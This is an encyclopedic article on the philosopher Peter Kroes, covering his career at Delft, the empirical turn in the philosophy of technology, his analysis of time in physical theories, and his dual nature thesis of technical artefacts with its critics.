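# Peter Kroes: From Physics to the Philosophy of Technology at Delft

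## Career, collaborators and main works

Peter Kroes (born 1950) is a Dutch philosopher who trained as an engineering physicist and held a chair at Delft University of Technology from 1995 until he retired in 2016. His main subject is the technical artefact, a physical object that people design and make to serve a practical function, such as a screwdriver or a steam engine. He is best known for the dual nature thesis, the claim that such an object cannot be adequately described in purely physical terms or in purely intentional ones (people's beliefs, aims and plans). To understand a screwdriver, for example, one must know both what it is for and the physical properties, such as shape and hardness, that make it work. Before he turned to technology, Kroes wrote about time in physical theories. In his later work he argued that artefacts are not morally neutral.

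Kroes took his degree in engineering physics at Eindhoven University of Technology in 1974, according to a short biography that KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institution, printed for a lecture he gave in Utrecht. He received his doctorate from Nijmegen in 1982 for a study of philosophical problems about time in physics. In the preface to the 1985 book that grew out of his dissertation, he names Paul Scheurer and Guy Debrock as his mentors in science and philosophy, and says that many of the book's ideas go back to Scheurer. From 1995 he held a chair at Delft in general philosophy, in particular philosophy of technology.

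KIVI and his publishers name no post that Kroes held between his doctorate and his chair, and they mention no inaugural or farewell lecture. His publications show some of what he worked on in those years. The page *Peter Kroes* on the MaRDI portal, which indexes mathematical literature, lists a 1984 article in the journal *Centaurus* on the historian Paul Forman, who had argued that German physicists after the First World War gave up causality partly to suit a hostile intellectual climate. Kroes also wrote a chapter with A. Sarlemijn on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's attack on fundamental laws in physics. He followed this with a 1992 chapter on the role of design in engineering theories, using Pambour's theory of the steam engine as its case. He was therefore writing about engineering design as well as physics at least three years before he went to Delft.

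Philip Brey, then a young assistant professor in his first job, recalls in *Recent Developments in Dutch and European Philosophy and Ethics of Technology* that Kroes arrived at Delft with a research programme and the question of how anyone can properly understand the consequences of technology without understanding technology itself. The department had three members, Kroes, Brey and Henk Zandvoort, a specialist in engineering ethics. By 2019 it had more than forty. Some of that growth had causes outside Delft, since a national rule of the mid-1990s required Dutch university research programmes to have a well-defined focus, and the philosophers at all three technical universities (Delft, Twente and Eindhoven) independently chose technology. In 2007 Kroes was one of four founders of 3TU.Ethics, the three universities' joint centre for ethics and technology.

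### The empirical turn

Kroes's programme was a reaction to an older philosophy of technology, which for much of the twentieth century was about what technology does to people. In *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, Brey (2010) calls these earlier writers the classical philosophers of technology and explains their work as a response to the Enlightenment's faith in progress, which was hard to keep after two world wars and Hiroshima. Martin Heidegger held that modern technology had turned the world, including people, into a stock of resources. Jacques Ellul described technology as an autonomous force that builds institutions according to its own logic. Nearly all of these writers came from the humanities or the social sciences and had little first-hand knowledge of engineering, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. They tended to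 treat technology as a black box, a single thing whose inside needed no study.

By the 1980s many in the field found this too gloomy and fatalistic, and so general that it offered little on any particular technology. Some of the critics kept the old interest in society but became more concrete. Kroes, his colleague Anthonie Meijers and the American philosopher Joseph Pitt went further and complained that the philosophy of technology was not really about technology.

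In *Techniekfilosofie in de Dual Nature traditie*, slides for a lecture to Dutch engineers, Kroes (2015) reduces the empirical turn to three shifts. The first is from the use of technology to its development, above all design, which is what opening the black box means. The second is from a normative to a descriptive approach, so that the philosopher works out what engineers do before judging it. The third is from moral to non-moral topics, such as what a function is or what sort of knowledge an engineer has. Kroes still leaves room for ethics. He cites Pitt's view that social criticism of technology has to wait for a better understanding of what technology is, and he closes the lecture with a moral thesis of his own.

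In the movement's manifesto, a collection of papers titled *The empirical turn in the philosophy of technology*, Kroes and Meijers (2000) called on philosophers of technology to reorient themselves towards the practice of engineering. Their model was the philosophy of science, which had already gone through a similar turn. For the collection, Davis Baird wrote on instruments for spectrochemical analysis between 1937 and 1955, Pitt on the design mistakes in the Hubble space telescope, Meijers on the ontology of artefacts (what sort of thing an artefact is), and Kroes on engineering design. The collection also covered ethics, with a long exchange between Zandvoort and A. Vlot on engineering design and the law.

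Kroes and Meijers used "empirical" in a special sense. Their primary aim, in a passage quoted by Bosschaert and Blok (2022) in *The 'Empirical' in the Empirical Turn*, was "the clarification of the conceptual frameworks used in empirically adequate descriptions of technology". They did not ask philosophers to become sociologists of engineering. In practice, a philosopher watches engineers at work or reads their literature, identifies the concepts they rely on, builds a theory of those concepts, and checks that it coheres with the practice. The dual nature thesis came about in this way. Engineers describe the same object by both its structure and its function, and the philosophers wanted to know how the two descriptions are related. Meijers added that a good case study must help to clarify a concept, not merely illustrate one, and must contain the relevant details. It need not be representative,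 but it should not be insignificant.

Bosschaert and Blok doubt that this is enough. Social scientists follow set procedures to keep their preconceptions out of case studies, but philosophers who do their own case studies mostly do not, so Bosschaert and Blok call the results "impressionistic". This criticism has less force against Kroes than against philosophers who draw conclusions about society from their cases, because a single well-chosen example can show that a concept is confused. It does limit what he can claim about engineers in general. Bosschaert and Blok also raise an objection that is harder to answer when they question why empirical study should be confined to the engineering context, since technologies often have social effects that no engineer intended.

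Brey, who was present, thinks Kroes was "probably the first Dutch scholar" to propose the empirical turn. Scholars abroad were moving in a similar direction. In 1994 the American philosopher Carl Mitcham had already asked for descriptions of technology and its inner workings, and Pitt edited a volume on new directions in the field in 1995. A second movement at Twente, also called the empirical turn, had a different purpose. Hans Achterhuis took up American philosophers there, such as Don Ihde and Andrew Feenberg, who studied concrete technologies to understand their consequences for human beings and society. The Twente group studied design to understand those consequences, whereas the Delft group studied it for its own sake and drew more on the philosophy of science.

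Cera (2020), in *Beyond the Empirical Turn*, argues that both turns went too far in rejecting Heidegger. If there are only technologies, and no such thing as Technology, Cera argues, then the philosophy of technology has abolished its own subject and its practitioners have become problem-solvers. Cera considers Ihde the clearest case. The charge that philosophers now avoid ontology fits Kroes less well, because the nature of artefacts is his central topic. But Kroes's ontology concerns individual objects, and the Delft programme does set aside the question about technology as a whole that Cera wants to revive.

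In 2016 Kroes and Meijers edited a second collection on the subject with Maarten Franssen and Pieter Vermaas, *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, which has the same title as Brey's earlier article. Some of its sixteen essays carry out the programme of 2000 on particular topics, while others look for what should come next. In *Toward an Axiological Turn in the Philosophy of Technology*, Kroes and Meijers (2016) propose a turn towards values, in two forms. In the descriptive turn, philosophers describe and analyse the values at work in engineering, such as the weight that designers give to safety. Kroes and Meijers regard this as only an amendment to their original call. In the normative turn, philosophers also evaluate those values. This goes beyond the empirical turn because philosophers then take a stand themselves, and Kroes and Meijers discuss under what conditions they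 may do so.

The amendment softens the third shift by making values a proper topic, but it keeps the focus on technology and engineering practice, so Bosschaert and Blok's second objection still largely applies. Others in the volume wanted faster change. Brey (2016), in *Constructive Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation*, calls for a "societal turn", from academic analysis to work with policy makers and industry on better technology. By then the field had already moved a good way back towards moral questions. Brey estimated in 2019 that ethics often made up as much as 80 per cent of research in the Dutch departments, partly because that was where the funding was.

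### Collaborators

Kroes wrote and edited most of his books with others, many of whom had also come to philosophy from physics or engineering. His longest partnership was with Meijers. According to the TU/e profile *Anthonie Meijers*, Meijers studied mechanical engineering at Delft and philosophy at Utrecht, and wrote a Leiden dissertation on John Searle's theory of speech acts. He worked at Delft before becoming full professor at Eindhoven, where he retired in 2019. He and Kroes produced the two collections on the empirical turn and launched the research programme that gave the dual nature thesis its name. They presented the programme to the field in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers 2002). Meijers was also editor-in-chief of a large handbook of the philosophy of technology and engineering sciences (2009), for which Kroes edited the part on engineering design.

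Wybo Houkes was a principal researcher in that programme, which ran at Delft from 2000 to 2004 with funding from the Dutch research council. According to TU/e's *Wybo Houkes*, he had studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam and philosophy in Leiden, and his work in the programme led to his own theory of technical functions. He joined the Eindhoven group in 2001 and has chaired it since 2015.

Vermaas and Franssen stayed at Delft. Vermaas studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam and wrote his Utrecht doctorate on the philosophy of quantum mechanics. He has been at Delft since 1998, according to the Society for Philosophy and Technology (SPT 2022), and his topics there include technical functions and, more recently, design methods. Franssen has degrees in physics and history and a doctorate in philosophy. He arrived in 1996, and TU Delft's *Dr. Maarten Franssen* lists him as co-leader of the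 section's research programme from 1999 to 2011. His interests include how artefacts and the people who operate them form a single system. Both men edited the 2014 volume on artefact kinds and the 2016 collection with Kroes.

Ibo van de Poel holds a doctorate in science and technology studies and has worked at Delft since 1997, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ibo Van de Poel*. 4TU's *Ibo van de Poel* describes him as one of the architects of "design for values", a method for building ethical values into a technology as engineers design it. He wrote the 2011 textbook with Kroes, Vermaas, Franssen and Houkes.

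Peter-Paul Verbeek belongs to the Twente side of the field. He follows Ihde in studying how technologies mediate what people do and experience, and he extended this approach to morality. He held the Socrates chair at Delft from 2010 until 2012, according to Monoskop's *Peter-Paul Verbeek*, and later became rector of the University of Amsterdam. In 2010 Brey worried that the engineering-oriented and the society-oriented philosophers might drift apart. Kroes, from the first group, and Verbeek, from the second, edited a volume together on the moral status of artefacts.

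### Main works

- 1985, *Time: Its Structure and Role in Physical Theories*. The revised dissertation.
- 2000, *The Empirical Turn in the Philosophy of Technology*, edited with Meijers. The call to study engineering practice, with worked examples.
- 2009, *Functions in Biological and Artificial Worlds*, edited with Ulrich Krohs. Essays that compare functions in living things with functions in artefacts.
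- 2011, *A Philosophy of Technology: From Technical Artefacts to Sociotechnical Systems*, with Vermaas, Van de Poel, Franssen and Houkes. A textbook that starts from single objects and works up to systems of devices and people.
- 2012, *Technical Artefacts: Creations of Mind and Matter*. Kroes's own book on the dual nature of artefacts and on engineering design.
- 2014, *Artefact Kinds: Ontology and the Human-Made World*, edited with Franssen, Thomas Reydon and Vermaas. Essays on the kinds into which human-made things fall.
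- 2014, *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited with Verbeek. Essays on whether morality attaches to artefacts or only to their users.
- 2016, *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, edited with Franssen, Vermaas and Meijers. A look back at the 2000 volume and a search for the next step.

Kroes illustrated the question about kinds in his 2015 lecture with americium, an element first made in 1944. Although americium is a human product, nobody designed its atom, and it has no technical function. Kroes therefore says that people made it only in a weak sense, whereas they make a bicycle in a strong sense, because a bicycle has a technical function and is based on a design. He concludes that whether a thing belongs to a natural or a technical kind matters more than its origin, and that some human-made objects, such as synthetic diamonds, are therefore natural objects. "Natural"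 can thus mean either untouched by people or belonging to a natural kind, and those who appeal to nature in an argument about, say, genetically modified food have to decide which they mean.

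## Time in physical theories

Kroes wrote his 1982 dissertation, *An Inquiry into the Structure of Physical Time*, under Scheurer. Reidel published the revised version, *Time: Its Structure and Role in Physical Theories*, on 31 December 1984, with 1985 as its official date.

The book is about physical time, by which Kroes means time as physicists use it in their theories. In the preface, he addresses scientists and philosophers interested in the "no man's land" between their subjects, and says that he starts from physics but carries the problem into philosophy. He first asks what properties time has in a theory and what role the quantity *t* plays in it. One could instead start from our experience of the present as special and the past as gone, and then ask whether physics can accommodate it.

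### The structure of time

For Newton, time is an entity that exists by itself and has certain properties. Kroes, in his first chapter, *Physical Time and the Problem of its Structure* (1985), calls the set of these properties the structure of time. He stresses that they belong to time itself, whatever its relation to space and however physicists use it. In relativity, time loses much of this independence, and it is less clear what "the structure of time" refers to. Kroes examines three kinds of structure: order, topology and metric.

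The order of time is which events come before which. A list of kings in order of succession gives only this order. In Newtonian physics the order is total, meaning that for any two events, wherever they happen, either one is earlier or they are simultaneous. In Einstein's physics it is only partial, because observers disagree about the order of some pairs of events. If a flare erupts on the Sun and somebody on Earth sneezes five minutes later by Earth's reckoning, neither event can have influenced the other, because light needs more than eight minutes for the trip. An observer flying from the Sun towards the Earth at 0.7 of the speed of light would find that the sneeze came first. All observers agree on the order only if light, or something slower, could travel from one event to the other.

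Kroes also discusses two related ideas, cosmic time functions and causal theories of time. A cosmic time function assigns every event a number that increases along the history of every object, such as the time since the Big Bang in a model of an evenly expanding universe. This restores a single order for all events, but some solutions of Einstein's equations, such as Kurt Gödel's rotating universe, do not allow such a function. A causal theory of time instead explains order by influence, so that one event is earlier than another if it could affect it. But it is difficult to say which of two connected events is the cause without using the word "earlier".

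Topological properties of time are those that would survive if one stretched or squeezed it. They include whether time runs in a line or a circle, and whether it is continuous or comes in separate steps. Kroes also discusses temporal orientability, which concerns spacetime as a whole. A spacetime is temporally orientable if one can consistently mark a future direction at every point. On a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, an arrow that points across the band comes back reversed after one trip round. A spacetime with a similar twist in its time direction would have no consistent future direction.

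The metrical structure of time gives durations. If the list of kings also has dates, a reader can work out that one reign lasted twice as long as another. Physicists need clocks to measure durations. In Newtonian physics, two perfect clocks that separate and meet again show the same elapsed time, whatever their journeys. In Einstein's physics they generally do not, which leads to the twin paradox, in which a twin who travels at high speed comes home younger than the one who stayed.

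### Parameter time and coordinate time

In the second chapter of *Time*, Kroes (1985) examines the role of *t* and distinguishes parameter time from coordinate time. A parameter labels the successive states of one thing, whereas a coordinate helps to locate any event. On a walk, for example, latitude and longitude are coordinates because they apply to every place on the map. The number of kilometres walked is a parameter because it orders only the places along that route.

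Physicists can describe Newton's world as a three-dimensional space in which things move. Absolute time is then a parameter that labels the successive positions of, say, a planet. They can also describe Newton's world as a four-dimensional spacetime in which the planet's whole history is a single curve. Absolute time is then both a parameter and a coordinate, since the same number labels the points on the curve and dates events everywhere else. Because Newtonian physics never requires a separate quantity for each role, it is easy to overlook the difference between them.

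In relativity the roles separate. Proper time is what a clock carried along with an object would show, and it is the parameter on that object's path. Coordinate time belongs to a frame of reference and dates events throughout it. For a clock that moves through the frame at a steady speed *v*, with *c* for the speed of light:

proper time = coordinate time × √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

For example (the figures are not Kroes's), if a clock moves at 0.6 of the speed of light, *v*²/*c*² is 0.36, and the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8. The clock therefore advances by 8 years while 10 years of coordinate time pass.

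The same figures give a geometrical interpretation of the twin paradox, to which Kroes devotes a section of his first chapter. One twin flies out for five years of Earth time, covers three light-years, and returns at the same speed. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem with a minus sign, the length of each leg in spacetime is √(5² − 3²) = 4 years. The traveller's path is therefore 8 years long, while the path of the twin at home is 10 years long. The twins differ in age much as two roads between the same towns differ in length, except that in spacetime the straight path is the longest. A contradiction arises only if one assumes that the same amount of time must pass for both twins.

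Kroes returned to this puzzle in *The Clock Paradox, or How to Get Rid of Absolute Time* (1983), a discussion note in *Philosophy of Science*. He listed the technical university at Eindhoven as his affiliation. The note is part of a running debate in that journal, and its references include Schlegel's *The Clock Paradox* (1977) and Robert Weingard's review of one of Schlegel's books.

In general relativity, coordinate time can differ drastically from the time a clock measures, because it may be only a label that no clock shows. In the usual coordinates for a black hole, a falling object takes an infinite coordinate time to reach the event horizon, but a clock on board would show it crossing after a finite time.

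Kroes devotes a separate section to quantum mechanics. The standard theory gives the probabilities of the possible results when physicists measure a particle's position, but it treats time as a parameter, a number that the experimenter reads from a laboratory clock and uses to label the system's successive states. This makes quantum mechanics awkward to combine with relativity, which treats time and position as coordinates in much the same way.

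The chapter closes with the philosophical issues that the distinction raises. The distinction bears on the old complaint that physicists "spatialise" time by turning it into a fourth dimension. The complaint applies best to coordinate time, since proper time belongs to the history of one object and is less like a direction in space. But this does not show that proper time flows, since the count of kilometres along a route is as static as the map.

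### Time asymmetry and time flow

Kroes begins his third chapter by separating two things that people call the "arrow of time". Time asymmetry is a difference between the two directions of time. Time flow is the supposed movement of the present from the past towards the future. A strip of film that shows a cup falling and breaking has asymmetry without flow, because anyone can tell which end is the beginning even when the film is not running.

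Kroes discussed the flow of time separately in a *Synthese* article, *Objective versus minddependent theories of time flow* (1984). He cites both camps. Storrs McCall had defended objective flow by describing the universe as a tree that keeps losing its unrealised future branches, and he identified the passage of time with this loss. Adolf Grünbaum held that events are present only in relation to a conscious being aware of them, so a universe without minds would have an earlier and a later but no now. J. J. C. Smart had objected in 1949 to the picture of time as a river. A river flows at so many metres per second, but time could only flow at so many seconds per second, which is uninformative. This objection works well against the metaphor but less well against McCall, who needs no moving present. He does, however, have to explain in what sense the branches vanish one after another if not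 in time.

Around the same time, Kroes edited a Nijmegen collection, *Nature, time and history. Part II* (1985), which includes C. M. A. Pennartz's study of time and consciousness in Husserl and Bergson.

Asymmetry is easier to pin down than flow, because one can test a law for it. Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration:

*F* = *m* d²*x*/d*t*²

Reversing time means replacing *t* with −*t*. Velocity, the rate of change of position, then changes sign. Acceleration, the rate of change of velocity, changes sign twice and so stays the same. If the force depends only on position, as gravity does, Newton's laws also hold for the reversed motion. For example, a film of a planet's orbit played backwards shows an orbit that those laws allow.

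Films of everyday events can look strange in reverse. If a block slides across a table and stops, the reversed film shows a block at rest that picks up speed by itself. Whether the process is irreversible depends on the level of description, another of Kroes's topics. At the level of the block it is, since friction always opposes the motion. But the block's energy has gone into the motion of molecules, and if every molecule exactly reversed its velocity, together they would push the block back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time* makes the general point that a documentary run backwards surprises the viewer but shows nothing that violates the fundamental laws.

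Kroes also covers a known exception among elementary particles. The neutral K-meson, a short-lived particle, behaves slightly differently under time reversal. The effect is very small and does not explain why cups break and never reassemble.

Kroes also examines a probabilistic conception of asymmetry. This view is attractive because physical laws usually make a reversed process extremely unlikely rather than impossible. About a year earlier he had published a related article, *Traces, Prediction and Retrodiction* (1983). A beach may carry footprints from yesterday's walkers but never from tomorrow's, which is one reason inference to the past (retrodiction) so often differs from prediction.

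Kroes ends the chapter by relating the asymmetry of time to temporal orientability, which is easily confused with it. If time is orientable, we can keep its two directions apart consistently, as a traveller can on a straight, level road, even if nothing about time itself favours either direction. Asymmetry requires a difference between the directions themselves, like the difference between uphill and downhill on a sloping road.

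### The second law of thermodynamics

In the last chapter, *Thermodynamical Time Asymmetry and the Second Law of Phenomenological Thermodynamics* (1985), Kroes begins with seven kinds of asymmetry that Roger Penrose listed in 1979. They are the decay of the K-meson, observation in quantum mechanics, the general increase of entropy, the retardation of radiation (waves spread out from a source after it emits them), psychological time, the expansion of the universe, and the contrast between black holes and their time-reversed counterparts, white holes. Kroes discusses each briefly, then limits himself to the thermodynamical kind.

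This is the most familiar of the seven. Heat passes from hot things to cold ones and the smell of coffee spreads through a room, and neither process runs backwards (*Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Phenomenological thermodynamics describes such processes in terms of heat, work and temperature, without assuming anything about atoms. One common form of its second law is that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. A body at temperature *T* gains entropy *Q*/*T* when it takes in heat *Q*, and loses *Q*/*T* when it gives off the same amount.

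Suppose 100 joules of heat pass from a large body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin (again, the example is not Kroes's). The hot body loses 100/400 = 0.25 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the cold one gains 100/300, or about 0.333. Total entropy rises by about 0.083 joules per kelvin. If the heat went the other way, the total would fall by the same amount, which would violate the second law.

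Newton's laws place no such restriction on the molecules that make up the two bodies. Kroes contrasts two programmes for dealing with this mismatch. In the mechanical programme, physicists try to derive the second law from the motions of particles. Ludwig Boltzmann made the classic attempt in 1872 with his H-theorem. He defined a quantity *H* for the molecules of a gas, which behaves like entropy with the sign reversed, and argued that collisions can never make it rise. His critics replied that if *H* falls during some motion of the gas, it rises when all the velocities are reversed, and mechanics allows this reversed motion too. Boltzmann had gone beyond mechanics by assuming that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities, without assuming the same of molecules that have just collided. This introduced the asymmetry in time.

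The statistical version of the theorem avoids the objection, but it cannot explain an asymmetry by itself because, as Kroes notes, it is time symmetrical. A gas in a highly ordered state will very probably be less ordered a moment later, because disordered arrangements are much more numerous. For the same reason, it was very probably less ordered a moment earlier.

He then considers two possible sources of the missing ingredient. The first is human observation, since people see a gas only coarsely and cannot follow each molecule. But coffee presumably cools whether or not anyone is watching. The second is that no real system is completely isolated, so small outside disturbances spoil the delicate motions that would restore order. This is physically more plausible, but one then has to explain why the disturbances do not have the same effect in both directions of time.

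In the thermodynamical programme, physicists stop trying to derive thermodynamics from mechanics. In one of the two forms Kroes considers, mechanics is a special case of thermodynamics, roughly the case in which friction and heat flow are negligible. The reversibility of Newton's laws is then an idealisation, so it is less puzzling how irreversible processes can arise from reversible laws. Scheurer probably influenced Kroes here, since Kroes's article on time flow cites the 1974 book on phenomenological thermodynamics that Scheurer wrote with the physicist Ernst Stueckelberg.

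The other form makes the two theories complementary, a term Niels Bohr introduced for quantum physics. Each description is legitimate, but the conditions for using one exclude the other. For instance, one gives a gas a definite temperature by letting it exchange heat with its surroundings, but then one cannot track its molecules exactly.

Both forms avoid the reversibility objection, but they give up the mechanical programme's explanation of how entropy relates to molecules. They also give up its account of the small chance decreases in entropy that physicists observe in microscopic systems, which a strict second law would rule out.

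Later work casts doubt on the assumption that the asymmetry of thermodynamics comes from its second law. Uffink (2020) separates time asymmetry from irreversibility and examines versions of the law from Carnot to Lieb and Yngvason. In Max Planck's famous version, the law is that natural processes are irreversible. Many other versions involve neither irreversibility nor asymmetry, and Uffink concludes that the second law has nothing to do with the arrow of time.

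Brown and Uffink, in *The Origins of Time-Asymmetry in Thermodynamics*, trace the asymmetry to the "minus first law", the principle that an isolated system settles into equilibrium. In the example of the two bodies, the entropy sum shows which way heat may pass, but not that it will pass or continue to do so until the temperatures are equal. If Brown and Uffink are right, Kroes's contrast between the two programmes still stands, but it is the tendency towards equilibrium that physicists must either derive from mechanics or accept as basic.

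## How physical structure and function meet in technical artefacts

Engineers describe the things they make in two ways. A television set is an arrangement of parts that obeys the laws of physics, and it is also a device for producing moving pictures. In *Technological Explanations*, Kroes (1998) calls these the structural and the functional description. The structural description omits the device's purpose, because physics has no concept of purpose, while the functional description omits its internal structure, since anything that produced moving pictures would fit it. The dual nature thesis is that a technical artefact needs both descriptions. An object has a function only where people can use it as a means to an end, and without its function a television set would be just a physical object.

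In his 2015 lecture, Kroes compared americium with a bicycle to show that an object can be made by people without being a technical artefact. The americium in a smoke detector has a function only because engineers put it there. Kroes also lists patentability as a difference between the two, but this is a poor test, because Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first made americium, obtained a US patent on the element in 1964.

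In the same lecture, Kroes asks what a technical object is for, what it consists of and how one should use it. The answers give its function, structure and use plan. For an americium atom, only the question about structure has an answer. For social objects such as money, structure hardly matters. Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *Reply to Critics*, note that one can understand much of what money is while ignoring its chemistry, but that nobody can understand a car engine that way.

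### The Newcomen engine

Design usually starts from a required function and ends with a blueprint of a structure, and Kroes wanted to know how engineers get from one to the other. They cannot deduce the structure from the function, because different designs can meet the same requirements. Instead they rely on a plausible hypothesis, as archaeologists do when they reason in the other direction, from a stone tool's structure to what it was for. Kroes examined this reasoning in detail for the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that drained mines from about 1712.

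The engine works in a cycle. Water boils into steam, which takes up far more room. When an operator opens a valve, steam enters a cylinder, and its pressure, helped by the weight on the pump side, raises a piston. The operator then closes the valve and injects cold water. The steam condenses and leaves a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere, pressing with about one kilogram of force on every square centimetre, pushes the piston down. A chain connects the piston to a large beam, whose other end rises and lifts the pump rods.

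Given the physics, the design and the operating steps, it follows that the pump rods move. One might object that this explanation already contains functions, since "piston" and "valve" are names for what the parts do. Kroes thinks that engineers could in principle replace such words with shapes, materials and changes of state, though the explanation would become much more complicated. He finds the real gap between two statements:

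1. The Newcomen engine makes the pump rods go up and down.
2. Making the pump rods go up and down is what the Newcomen engine is for.

The explanation supports only statement 1. Suppose somebody connects the beam to a flywheel that drives spinning machines. The engine now has a different function, although its boiler, cylinder and beam work exactly as before. If the physics, the design and the operating steps implied a function, they would have to imply both the old function and the new one. Similarly, the Moon causes the tides, but that is not its function.

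Kroes then tries the opposite direction. If an engine has the function *F* of driving mine pumps, it must deliver a certain kind of motion, which engineers can write down as a list of structural properties:

*F*(*x*) → *S*₁(*x*), …, *S*ₙ(*x*)

Suppose another engine, *y*, has all the properties on the list. Inferring that *y* has the function *F* would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that a heavy stone must be a paperweight because paperweights have to be heavy. Engineers can thus reason from the structure to the motion it produces, and from the function to the motion it requires, but they cannot deduce the function from the structure.

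Kroes's proposed bridge is a rule of action. It starts from a causal relation:

*X* is the cause of *Y*.

If people are able to bring about *X*, they can adopt a rule:

To realise *Y*, see to it that *X* takes place.

Starting the engine makes the pump rods move, so anyone who wants the rods to move should start the engine. This rule is reliable if the causal relation is well established and nothing interferes, although it does not follow logically from that relation. Somebody who acts on the rule uses the engine as a means to an end, and the engine acquires its function in this context. The engine's structure still matters, because the causal relation would not hold without it.

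Jeroen de Ridder, also at Delft, thinks that such rules are too easy to come by. In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (2006), he points out that a rock star can use an electric guitar to play licks or to smash loudspeakers. Each use yields a good rule of action, yet smashing loudspeakers is not what the guitar is for. He argues that Kroes has merged the question of when it is correct to say that an artefact has a certain function with the question of how its structure enables it to perform that function. An account of mechanisms can answer the question about structure and leave the "ought" to a separate theory of functions, a move De Ridder calls passing the buck.

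The guitar example is a successful objection to the rule of action, which Kroes had offered only as a possible answer. It does not undermine the flywheel argument. De Ridder also relies on that argument's conclusion that nobody can infer an artefact's function from its physical make-up.

### Functions and dispositions

In *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, Kroes (2001) insisted that a theory of functions must separate proper effects from accidental ones. He was criticizing the view that a function is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile because it tends to break when hit. Likewise, on this view, a nutcracker has its function because it is likely to break nuts open in the right circumstances.

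Kroes tests the idea with Rudolf Carnap's 1936 analysis of the word "soluble". One cannot define a soluble object as one that dissolves if somebody puts it in water. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so anything that never touched water would count as soluble. Carnap instead gave two rules, which apply only to objects that somebody does put in water:

- If the object dissolves, it is soluble.
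- If the object does not dissolve, it is not soluble.

Kroes replaces "soluble" with "a copying machine", and being put in water with being correctly installed and used. Both rules then fail. One would count almost any bureaucracy as a copying machine, because it produces copies of documents as a by-product of its work. The other would exclude a copying machine with a paper jam, because it produces no copies.

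The contrast is less clean than Kroes suggests, because Carnap's second rule can fail for sugar too. A lump of sugar in water already saturated with sugar stays whole, yet it is still soluble. But nobody would call the lump faulty, whereas the jammed copier is not doing what it should. Likewise, a car can be good or bad, but there are no bad oxygen molecules. Kroes needs this difference in standards to conclude that functions are not dispositions of the same kind as fragility. He leaves open whether a different notion of disposition could cover functions.

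The philosopher Beth Preston limited such standards to proper functions, which depend on an object's history. Kroes disagrees, because an orange crate can be a bad chair, for instance a dangerous one, even though nobody made it for sitting on. He admits that there is no sharp line between a bad car and something that is no longer a car, for example when someone takes a car apart piece by piece.

### The research programme

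Kroes and Meijers made these questions the subject of the programme that the Dutch research council funded from 2000. It aimed for "a coherent conceptualization of technical artifacts" that would account for both structure and function. They complained that philosophers nearly always studied functions in biology, even though biologists had borrowed the concept from designed things.

The programme had two lines of research, each with a postdoctoral and a doctoral project. The first line dealt with function and physical structure. Its postdoctoral project was about the conceptual and ontological relations between them, and its doctoral project aimed to reconstruct design as a rational process that connects function, structure and intended use. The second line dealt with function and the intentions of designers and users. Its postdoctoral project was about how people can know what an artefact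 is for, and its doctoral project was about the social conditions a function requires.

Kroes and Meijers discussed the plan with three critics at a seminar in Aberdeen in July 2001. In *Understanding Technological Function*, Hansson (2002) recalls the seminar as one of the highlights of the conference. *Philosophy of technical artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers 2005) presents the joint Delft-Eindhoven programme that followed, planned for 2005 to 2010.

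### Use plans and artefact kinds

Houkes and Vermaas developed the theory of functions to which De Ridder passes the buck. Their basic notion is the use plan, a series of actions towards a goal in which the user handles the artefact at least once. In De Ridder's summary, a person can justifiably ascribe a function to an artefact, relative to a use plan, if three conditions hold:

- The person believes that the artefact has a certain capacity, and that this capacity helps the plan to succeed.
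- The person can justify these beliefs, whether by the text on the packaging or by engineering science.
- The people who developed the plan chose the artefact for that capacity and communicated the plan to others.

This accounts for the guitar, because its makers chose it for its sound and sell it for making music. Malfunction is harder to account for. If someone has secretly removed the microphone from your phone, you can still justifiably say that the phone is for making calls. Once you find out, you no longer believe that it has the capacity to make calls, and the theory seems to imply that it has lost its function. De Ridder therefore amends the first condition to require a belief that the artefact has *or should have* the capacity.

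In his 2012 book, Kroes combines theories of technical functions and technical artefact kinds, and analyses engineering design from the same point of view. He describes technical artefacts as hybrid objects with physical and intentional features. His 2015 lecture shows how this differs from Houkes and Vermaas's approach. For Kroes, function is one of an artefact's defining properties, and whether an object belongs to a technical kind depends on human design. Houkes and Vermaas start from the plan, and the same object can play different roles in different plans. In a passage that Vaccari (2011) quotes in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, they conclude that functions are not easily interpreted as intrinsic or essential properties of artefacts.

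Suppose somebody buys a screwdriver and uses it only to open tins of paint. Kroes holds that its design makes it a screwdriver whatever the owner does with it. Houkes and Vermaas hold that it has a function relative to the manufacturer's plan and can acquire another if others adopt the owner's plan, but that neither function is part of its essence. Kroes's view fits the way engineers classify their products, while the plan-based view more easily explains how users find new purposes for old things.

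### Objections and replies

Carl Mitcham, one of the critics in Aberdeen, asked why artefacts should have only two natures. In *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, Mitcham (2002) noted that artefacts have physical, chemical, structural and dynamic characteristics, and perhaps just as many non-physical ones. He also wondered whether the thesis merely continues Descartes's dualism of mind and body and is open to the same objections.

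Kroes and Meijers reply that the main divide is between intentional and non-intentional properties. An artefact's chemistry is non-intentional, while its function, cultural meaning and beauty are intentional. This division gives exactly two kinds of property, but only trivially, since every property is either intentional or not. It also makes function only one intentional property among several.

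Kroes and Meijers set aside the question of whether functions ultimately reduce to physical properties. Even if they do, engineers still use both physical and functional descriptions, and someone has to explain how the two fit together. This is a good defence of a thesis about descriptions, but a weaker defence of a thesis about what artefacts are. Kroes and Meijers want to defend the second thesis too, because by "nature" they mean an artefact's fundamental character.

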